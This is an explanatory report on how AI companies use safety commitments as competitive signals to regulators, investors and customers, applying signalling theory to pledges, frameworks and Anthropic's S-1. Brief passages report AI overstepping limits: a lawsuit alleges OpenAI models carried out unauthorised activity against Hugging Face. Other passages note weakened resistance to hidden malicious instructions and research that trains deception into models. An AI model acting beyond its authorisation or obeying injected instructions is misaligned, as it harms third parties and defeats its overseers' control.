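# AI companies' safety commitments as competitive strategy: signals to regulators, investors and customers

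## What safety-positioning is and whom it addresses

Safety-positioning means presenting a company as safer or more responsible than its rivals, through statements or visible actions. It is widespread among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, publish policies on dangerous capabilities, sign pledges to governments, call for regulation and warn of catastrophe. They also compete hard for capital, customers, staff and political favour.

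On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its S-1, the registration statement US securities regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned prospective buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that safety might not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Three weeks later Anthropic priced the shares at $83 (Anthropic 2026), in what the Los Angeles Times calls the biggest public stock offering ever (*Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

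Anthropic presented the sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Six weeks before the filing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had cited safety as a reason to delay his own company's listing, as Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported on 12 September in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, quotes Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public.

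Two rivals thus cited the same concern to explain opposite acts, which is a good reason to separate a commitment's effects from the motives behind it. This report examines the effects. Outsiders may learn something about a company from a safety commitment that they could not learn otherwise. The commitment may also win business or investment, shape the laws that govern the industry, or change how the company trains and releases its models. None of these effects requires a particular motive. A sincere pledge can still attract customers, and a statute or contract that refers to a pledge can bind a company that made it cynically. The evidence of effects is also better, because contracts, share prices, lobbying disclosures and release dates can be checked, while most of what is known about intentions comes from executives' own accounts.

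Anthropic's warning shows how hard it is to infer motive from a text. Companies that sell shares have to disclose material risks, so a candid company and a calculating one would both have written something like it. The Los Angeles Times reports that some people see the warnings as simple transparency, while critics see a company dwelling on catastrophe and then offering itself as the remedy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

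### The instruments

Companies position themselves on safety through founding charters and corporate form, frontier safety frameworks, voluntary commitments to governments, system cards, delayed or restricted releases, support for laws, and public warnings.

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of AI guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and put the charter's length at 441 words. Such a charter is a statement of purpose, and the company can rewrite it when it likes. Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation. Corporate form is harder to change than a charter because it is set out in the company's certificate of incorporation.

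Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation run it for the benefit of its stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists on its cover three things that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's certificate. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how much weight each gets, and the Delaware statute lets only stockholders above a minimum holding, not members of the public, sue over that decision. Few public benefit corporations have listed on a stock exchange, and those few are much smaller than Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public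 benefit corporation in October 2025. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation, like Meta and Microsoft.

Anthropic has added other governance arrangements to its legal form. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds special shares that elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold a separate share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the choice of the remaining directors. On thezvi's reading, this leaves the founders in charge indefinitely, because they and the employees, who have their own special voting class, can together overrule the Trust.

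A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes how it will test models for it. It then specifies the safeguards it will have in place before going further with a model that reaches that level of capability, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters on its answers. Some frameworks have also contained a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are missing. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it since. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published equivalents.

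A system card is a narrower report that a company publishes alongside a new model. It describes what testers tried, what the model could do and where its safeguards failed. OpenAI released one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

When companies make a voluntary commitment to a government, they promise to do things the law doesn't require. The government gives the promise publicity and some authority, but has no penalty for the breach itself if a company breaks it. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) describes an early set of commitments, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *White House, major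 AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, within an approach that remains self-regulatory. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

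Britain has a counterpart to the Washington accord, the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that several developers had agreed to the principles, which the nonprofit Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. The signatories include Microsoft, which did not sign the Washington accord.

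Outsiders can observe a company's release decisions. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model on 9 November 2026 and restricted one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations it had vetted through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Companies also support laws. Hagendorff noted in 2019 that Google was asking for more concrete rules on AI, and in September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. Companies also issue public warnings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models.

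### The audiences

Safety-positioning addresses people who cannot see inside the company, and competitors cannot see inside either. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman on 18 November 2026 about Anthropic's safety practices, he answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing" (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

Regulators, here including lawmakers, prosecutors and government buyers, have the strongest powers. They can write lighter or heavier rules, consult a company while drafting them, award it contracts or take it to court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems after its models carried out unauthorised activity against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

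Governments can also punish a company for a safety stance. Nolan recounts that in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

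Officials mostly cannot observe how a model behaves before its release, or which test results a company chose to leave out. To do so, they need a legal right of inspection or an invitation. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a company, narrows this gap somewhat. On the day of the California lawsuit, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in teams from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models. METR had already reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, a figure nobody could have worked out from the company's products.

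Investors can withhold capital, sell their shares or sue a company that misled them. At Anthropic they can do little by voting because of the founders' share. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to look in the S-1 for material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and any sign that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Ordinary financial accounts would show little of this.

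Business customers reward a company by signing and renewing contracts. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, up from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025. Customers learn a good deal from daily use, such as how often a model makes mistakes in their line of work. But they cannot see how the company trained the model, and they have little way of knowing how it would behave in situations they have not yet encountered.

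Employees see more of what a company does than its other audiences do. They reward an employer by contributing scarce skills, and they can resign or speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a message accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". But an employee on one team may know little about what another team found or what the board discussed, and someone considering a job offer knows even less.

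The public acts less directly, by using or avoiding consumer products, protesting, opposing data centres and voting. In August 2026, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would name popular hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk factor. On the first day of trading, a protest sign outside the company's headquarters read "I urge you to urge me to stop", a line from a television sketch mocking Amodei. Most people form their view of a company's safety work from press coverage and the chatbot itself.

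One act can reach several of these audiences, with different results. Anthropic lost a government buyer when it refused the Pentagon, and it told investors that the dispute might also lead commercial customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

### Safety-washing, ethics-washing and AI-washing

Critics who think a company's words outrun its conduct speak of "washing", on the model of greenwashing.

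Ethics-washing is the older charge. It comes from the late 2010s, when Google, Microsoft, IBM and others published principles for AI. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, applies the term to companies that talk about ethics in order "to defuse criticism and resist government regulation" but do not bind themselves to act on it. Hagendorff argued along the same lines that industry guidelines serve to persuade legislators that self-governance is enough. The principles in dispute dealt mainly with present-day harms. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of his 21 documents, and he found none that discussed malevolent general AI or existential threats. (That is a strict reading, since OpenAI's charter was among the 21 and concerns artificial general intelligence from its first line.)

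A company is safety-washing when it claims more safety than its conduct supports, where safety covers dangerous capabilities, loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Ethics-washing concerns a different subject, and Green's definition of it also includes a purpose, to deflect critics and regulators. The definition of safety-washing includes no purpose, so a company can be guilty of it through overconfidence, for example by promising a safeguard that its engineers then fail to build.

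AI-washing is the separate practice of making false or inflated claims about using AI. In March 2024 the US securities regulator penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for advertising AI that they did not use as described. The offence has little relevance to frontier developers, since they clearly do use AI.

### Chronology, 2018–2026

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its charter.
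- 2021: former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
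- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- February 2025: Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks, and xAI a draft.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- October 2025: OpenAI's for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation.
- February 2026: President Trump directs federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
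- 1 June 2026: Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its S-1.
- 12 September 2026: Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House accord.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files its S-1 publicly.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading.
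- 3 December 2026: the White House and the accord's signatories set deadlines.
- 4 December 2026: the trade press reports the Dumfries House Principles.
- 31 December 2026: deadline for the accord's signatories to hire external auditors.

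## When a safety commitment gives outsiders information

Outsiders cannot see how careful a frontier developer is, so they have to infer it from signals, meaning statements or acts they can observe. Economists and political scientists worked out when such inferences are sound, mostly by thinking about job applicants and states on the brink of war.

### Costly signals, cheap talk and commitment

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell before hiring which applicants are productive. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's output, but y units of it cost a weaker applicant y in money and effort, and a stronger applicant only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant skips education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and a stronger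 one gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 meets both conditions, so the employer can then infer each applicant's productivity from their education.

This is a separating outcome, in which the two types act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. It depends on the gap between the types' costs. Likewise, a costly signal from an AI company is an act that informs outsiders because it would cost a careless company more than a careful one. Announcing a large safety budget isn't enough. If Spence's employer raises the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9, the stronger applicants spend more but the sorting gets no better.

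The same job market can also settle into a pooling outcome, in which both types of worker do the same thing and the employer learns nothing. Suppose the employer believes that anyone below the threshold is weak and that people above it are a mixture of both types. If the threshold is low enough, everybody gets the diploma, because the employer would assume that anyone without it was weak. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information.

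Two of Spence's assumptions fit AI companies badly. In his model, employers learn how good each worker is after hiring them, and correct mistaken beliefs before the next round. Outsiders get much poorer feedback on AI safety. A careless company may go years without a visible accident and a careful one may have one early, so a wrong belief about either can last. Spence also assumed that job applicants are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers are few and make claims to the same audiences year after year, so they have some reason to tell the truth now if they need to be believed later.

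Cheap talk, a message that is free to send and binds nobody, can still inform. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some number and a receiver who acts on what the sender reports. In the model, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the number lies, and the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are closer. For example, a company that privately rates a model's danger from 0 to 100 might credibly report one of five bands if it wants nearly what the regulator wants. If their interests were further apart, the regulator could believe only "low" or "high", and if they were far enough apart, it could believe nothing the company reported. On this account, vague safety language may be as precise as a company can credibly be, rather than a sign of bad drafting.

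*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. When a company's claims can be checked in this way, outsiders have reason to be suspicious of silence, because a company with good results would normally show them.

Promises about future conduct raise a further difficulty, since keeping them may become inconvenient. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution in the 1950s, when the United States needed other countries to believe that it would fight to defend distant interests. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) explains his idea that states can make commitments more credible by tying their own hands. A commitment is credible in this sense if its maker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

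Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of signal, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating consequences they will face at home if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they pay at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He added that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

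A company ties its hands when it announces that it will pause under stated conditions and would lose customers and staff if it broke that promise. It sinks costs when it builds a testing laboratory, but the laboratory may be a weaker signal than it looks because the company also needs to test its models to sell them.

### A pause pledge in numbers

In an invented case, two companies, one careful and one careless, are deciding whether to make a pause pledge. If outsiders believe a company is careful, it gains 10 through contracts, recruits or lighter regulation. Honouring the pledge would cost the careless company 14 but the careful company only 4, because the careful company already runs most of the tests and would seldom have to stop for long. A company that makes no pledge gains nothing and has no costs.

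If the pledge is binding, the careful company gains 6 by making it and the careless company would lose 4, so only the careful company makes it. Outsiders can therefore treat the pledge as proof of care.

Now suppose that either company can drop the pledge later for a penalty of 3, perhaps a week of bad press. Both companies pledge, and both expect to come out 7 ahead as long as outsiders believe them. Once outsiders realise that the careless company pledges too, the reward shrinks, but both will keep pledging while it stays above 3, because a company that stayed silent alone would look careless. Since both pledge, outsiders can't use the pledge to tell which company is careful. Dropping the pledge doesn't show that a company is careless either, because even the careful company gets 7 by dropping it and only 6 by honouring it. When a company drops such a pledge, as Anthropic did in February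 2026, that alone doesn't establish that the company was careless when it made the promise.

If the penalty for breaking a pledge is 7, both companies make the pledge. The careless company breaks it once it becomes expensive to honour, and still comes out 3 ahead because looking careful is worth 10. The careful company keeps its word because honouring the pledge costs it less than the penalty. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the announcement but a good deal when the pledge first becomes expensive. The penalty has to exceed 10 to keep the careless company from pledging at all.

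Competition can also stop a pledge from informing outsiders by making it too expensive even for the careful company. Suppose the pledge is binding again, but rivals would now take so many customers during a pause that honouring it costs the careful company 12. Pledging would leave it 2 worse off, so neither company pledges, and outsiders can't tell which one is careful.

| Terms of the pledge | Careful company's net gain from pledging | Careless company's net gain from pledging | What outsiders can infer |
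|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be dropped | 6 | −4 | A company that pledges is careful |
| Can be dropped for 3 | 7 | 7 | Nothing |
| Can be dropped for 7 | 6 (keeps it) | 3 (drops it) | Nothing at first, then a good deal when the pledge is tested |
| Cannot be dropped, fierce competition | −2 | −4 | Nothing, since neither pledges |

The gains in the table are those available while outsiders believe the pledge.

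In general, a pledge distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if a reputation for care is worth more than the pledge costs a careful company and less than it costs a careless one. If that reputation became worth 15 instead of 10, the careless company would gain 1 even from a binding pledge, so both companies would make it. A pledge that is informative when little money is at stake may therefore stop being so when a reputation for care becomes more profitable.

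Real companies don't divide so neatly, and outsiders usually have to think in probabilities. Suppose they believe beforehand that 30 percent of developers are careful. Suppose too that 90 percent of careful developers make some pledge and that 60 percent of careless ones do. Out of 100 developers, 30 are careful and 27 of those pledge, while 70 are careless and 42 of those pledge. That makes 69 pledges, 27 of them from careful developers, so a pledge raises the probability of care from 30 percent to about 39 percent. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

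P(careful | pledge) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39

Refusing to make a pledge is stronger evidence than making one. Only 3 of the 31 developers that make no pledge are careful, so the probability that a developer is careful falls to about 10 percent if it refuses. This helps explain why companies sign pledges that bring them little credit. It also suggests some caution in reading lists of signatories, because a company can be missing for reasons unrelated to safety, such as not having been invited.

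A second pledge would raise the figure again, to about 49 percent, but only if signing the first made a careless company no more likely to sign the second. That condition seems unlikely to hold for the commitments made to governments since 2023, because the same few companies signed most of them, and a company that has signed three can sign a fourth with little extra burden.

### One message, several audiences

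Frontier developers make most of their safety claims in public, where investors, regulators, customers and rivals all hear them. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked how one listener's presence affects what another can believe. In their model, a speaker knows which of two states the world is in and makes a claim to two listeners. The claim is unverifiable and not binding, and making it does not itself affect the speaker's payoff. Each listener then acts on what she believes, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from their two actions.

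Let v₁ be what the speaker gains when the first listener correctly believes that the world is in state 1, compared with her believing it is in state 2, and let v₂ be the corresponding gain when the world is in state 2. Let w₁ and w₂ be the same gains for the second listener. In private, the first listener can trust the speaker only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero, and the second only if w₁ and w₂ are, because otherwise he would rather lie in at least one state. In public he has to tell both listeners the same thing, so his claim is credible if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least zero.

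Suppose a company knows whether its new model is dangerously powerful or ordinary. Whichever is true, it wants investors to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it is ordinary, so neither group should trust a private briefing. Suppose also that if the model is powerful, telling the truth rather than lying gains the company 5 with investors and loses it 2 with regulators. If the model is ordinary, telling the truth loses it 2 with investors and gains it 5 with regulators. Telling the truth in public therefore gains the company 3 overall in either case, so both audiences can believe a public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One example they suggest is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

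Publicity can also destroy credibility. If the company instead gains 5 from candour with investors in both states, perhaps because disappointed investors would punish it later, a private briefing to investors becomes believable. If the company would still lose only 2 with regulators by telling the truth about a powerful model, a public statement is believable too, and regulators learn something they could not have learned on their own. But if it would lose 8, it would rather deny the danger in public. Investors then lose information they would have had in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Whether a public warning about AI is more or less credible than a private one therefore depends on which audience the company has more to fear from, and on how much.

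They also describe a speaker who does best by revealing nothing. A boss with two candidates for one promotion may prefer not to say who will get it, because both will stay if each thinks she has a chance. An AI company could be in a similar position if investors fund it in the hope of a very powerful model, while regulators hold back because they lack proof that the model is dangerous. Saying plainly what the model can do would lose the company either the investment or the regulators' restraint.

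This reasoning applies to claims that nobody can check. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that when a sender can certify its claims, mutual discipline disappears, and the sender may reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. This supports confidential inspection alongside published reports, at least for facts an inspector can verify. Statements to investors differ from both cases because companies can be held legally liable for misleading ones.

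Even a statement that is easy to make can hurt the speaker if it offends someone with influence. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020) bases a theory of political gestures on this idea, in which a speaker shows one group that it is on their side by alienating another. The speaker gains credibility only if the offended group has nearly as much influence as the favoured one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits this pattern better than most corporate statements, because the offended party was a large buyer that could retaliate. A company takes much less risk when it criticises an unpopular rival.

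### Beneficence signalling

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies. A beneficence signal is anything that can convey that a developer's technology and way of working are good for society. Examples include ethical principles, press releases and agreeing to an audit. Ordinary conduct also counts, because companies can't choose which of their visible acts outsiders treat as evidence. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test any company's record, but it identifies three ways in which a signal can fail to match the facts.

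How much a safety commitment tells outsiders depends partly on its fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for. Rosenstock borrows two cases from biology. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator demonstrates its agility, because a slow gazelle cannot make the leap. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, but harmless frogs can copy them. Most signals fall between these two cases. In practice, raising the cost of a signal has the same effect as making it harder to fake, since both deter companies that would send it without doing what it stands for. Giving an outside team continuing access to training runs is harder to fake than a statement of principles, provided that the company can't choose what the team sees.

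People read the same words differently in different settings. A company can mislead readers without saying anything false by emphasizing the tests its product passed and leaving out related ones it failed. Readers expect anyone reporting results to include the relevant ones, which is reasonable between colleagues but much less so with a seller. Rosenstock adds that companies may "launder" signals through academic or government channels, where audiences assume a shared interest in the truth.

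A milder version can occur when a company leaves nothing out. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian institute Simula, examines the card Anthropic published for the two models in June 2026. It says that the card reports declines in safety, including weaker resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, but reports them quietly under a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the problem as common to the frontier companies. Full disclosure gives quite a lot of information to a specialist who has time to read the whole card, but someone who reads only the summary may come away with the wrong impression.

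Signals also drift in meaning. When people are rewarded for meeting a measure, they pursue it for its own sake, and it stops tracking what it used to track. Rosenstock cites the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Small deceptions do more lasting damage than gross ones, because people keep trusting a term whose meaning has shifted only slightly.

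Having a frontier safety framework set Anthropic apart in September 2023. Its main rivals have since adopted their own, and California now requires large developers to publish one, so outsiders can infer very little from the fact that a company has a framework. The law deliberately created a pooling outcome, in which more and less careful companies send the same signal. That is reasonable enough if the aim is to change conduct, but anyone comparing companies now has to look at what each framework contains.

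Rosenstock is sceptical of asking how to make commitments credible. That approach assumes everyone wants the benefit of making a promise without having to keep it, which leaves outsiders trying to close loopholes. Intentions also "are not the sorts of things that can be detected". The alternative is to look for signs of trustworthiness in general: whether a company is competent, whether it recognises that others rely on it, and whether that reliance affects its decisions. The last matters most and is the hardest to observe, because outsiders would need to see a decision in which others' reliance on the company conflicted with its own interest, and companies mostly make such decisions in private.

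### CSET's four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner put more faith in commitments. *Decoding Intentions*, their October 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how policymakers can judge and reveal intentions in AI. Most of it concerns governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report appeared, which matters because the report compares OpenAI with Anthropic.

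CSET uses the four kinds of cost that Quek (2020) derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by extending Fearon's two. Quek classified signals by whether the sender incurs the cost at the outset or later, and by whether the cost depends on what happens afterwards.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
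| Sunk | At the outset | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, often in a stream | No, in the pure case | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At the outset | Yes: the sender can recover the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

The general definition in CSET's summary is narrower than this list, because it describes costly signals as statements or acts that will make the sender lose something if it backs down. That fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender has already incurred whatever it does next.

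Quek also ran experiments, in which all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments measured how believable people found the signals, not whether they were right to believe them, and a company might use the results to seem sincere for less money.

### Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but did not offer it commercially until March 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CSET's report treats the delay as a successful signal. It argues that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off among its competitors. Anthropic gave up possible future revenue, which the report calls an installment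 cost, to promote responsible norms in the industry. The report considers the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4 a less successful signal.

By delaying, Anthropic gave up months of revenue and any chance of owning the first chatbot the general public had heard of. That chance looks enormously valuable in hindsight, but the decision is evidence about the people who made it only in light of what they expected at the time. Anthropic probably expected to give up a good deal less than it did, because in mid-2022 few people thought a chatbot would become one of the fastest-growing consumer products on record. OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a research preview.

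Hardly anyone could see Anthropic holding back its model at the time. Its staff knew, and so did the people to whom it gave early access. Regulators, the press and most potential customers learned the reason when Anthropic explained it in March 2023, as it was starting to sell the product. That weakens the claim about norms, because rivals can't follow an example they haven't heard of. "Installment cost" is also a doubtful label, because Quek uses it for costs that the audience expects the sender to go on paying. Anthropic had announced no commitment to wait and could have ended the delay on any day by releasing the model. Outsiders heard about the cost only after it had been incurred, so for them it was closer to a sunk cost, reported by the company that stood to benefit from their approval.

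Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. It was about a year old and had little experience of selling anything. It had raised $580 million in April 2022 and did not need revenue urgently. Chatbots of that period were prone to embarrassing answers, which gave any company a commercial reason to hold back. Google, which had announced its LaMDA chatbot in 2021, also kept it to limited trials through 2022. Anthropic's stated reason may still be true, but a company with no special concern for catastrophe might well have done the same. If we guess that a careful company in Anthropic's position would have waited four times out of five, and an ordinary one half the time, the delay raises a 30 percent belief that Anthropic is careful to about 41 percent. The pledge in the earlier example had roughly the same effect. This estimate holds only for someone who accepts Anthropic's account of the facts.

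Four years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to release to the public because of its ability to attack computer systems. As the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes, Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could improve their defences. Outsiders could observe this decision as Anthropic made it, which is a clear improvement on 2022. It is less clear what a careless company would have lost by doing the same, because Anthropic was also showing every potential customer that it had an exceptionally capable model, which is publicity an ambitious company might have paid for.

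### Five points to check

These cases suggest five points to check in any safety commitment, whichever company makes it.

- **Cost.** What did the company give up, judged by what it knew at the time? OpenAI gave up nothing by publishing its charter. A company that delays a finished model while rivals are selling theirs gives up revenue every week.
- **Difference in cost between types.** Would a careless company have found the same act more expensive? An unrestricted audit passes this test fairly well, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it. Generous spending on safety research may not, if the research also makes the products better.
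- **Observability.** Who could see the act when it happened, and who heard of it later from the company? Employees can often judge a commitment that customers have to take on trust.
- **Reversibility.** What would it take to undo the commitment, and who would have to agree? A corporate certificate is harder to change than a published policy, but a group that controls enough votes can still amend it.
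- **Who verifies.** Does anyone other than the company check whether it kept its word, and can the company choose, pay or dismiss that person? An embedded evaluator who may publish unfavourable findings gives outsiders much more to go on than one who needs permission.

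## The case that safety competition raises standards

Rivals also watch a company's safety commitments and may copy one even if it gives outsiders little information. Anthropic hopes they will, and describes its aim as a race to the top, in which a company that benefits from its safety practices gives rivals a reason to adopt them. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said in November 2026 that the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

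The theory's holders emphasise different parts of it. Dario Amodei argues that safety sells. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he traced the company's commercial success to its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that they can easily control and understand. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said at the Nasdaq on the day of the share sale that Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. (That sits a little awkwardly with the theory, since a race to the top succeeds only if Anthropic stops being unusual.)

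Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent scaling policies and led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's, says less about customers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he hopes that companies will meet the targets they have announced to avoid embarrassment, and that lawmakers will find it easier to require what companies already do. Karnofsky is well informed but not independent, since he works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

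The argument has four premises. Useful safety research needs the most capable models, so people who care about safety have to build them. Customers want reliable models, so a careful company can afford to keep up. Rivals copy the practices they see rewarded. Once most companies follow a practice, it becomes a norm, and lawmakers can then require it of everyone.

### Research at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for building frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to learn how every method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough, on this view, because researchers have to retrain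 a model and examine its internal workings.

Critics object that a new company, even a safety-minded one, competes for the same chips, staff and customers and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously.

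Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. *Core views* says that the company must make every effort to avoid this, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. In Wiblin's summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky says that Anthropic can walk a "thin line" between racing to win and putting safety first.

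These reasons support working near the frontier better than they support leading it. Some of the research Anthropic described in 2023 didn't need frontier models. It had made progress in reverse-engineering small language models, and it planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to be dangerous. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model whose hacking ability it thought too dangerous for general release, which goes well beyond keeping up. How much this has sped up the race depends on how fast other companies would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic sold anything, so Anthropic can't have started the commercial race, but it has more influence on the pace now than it did then.

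### Whether care pays

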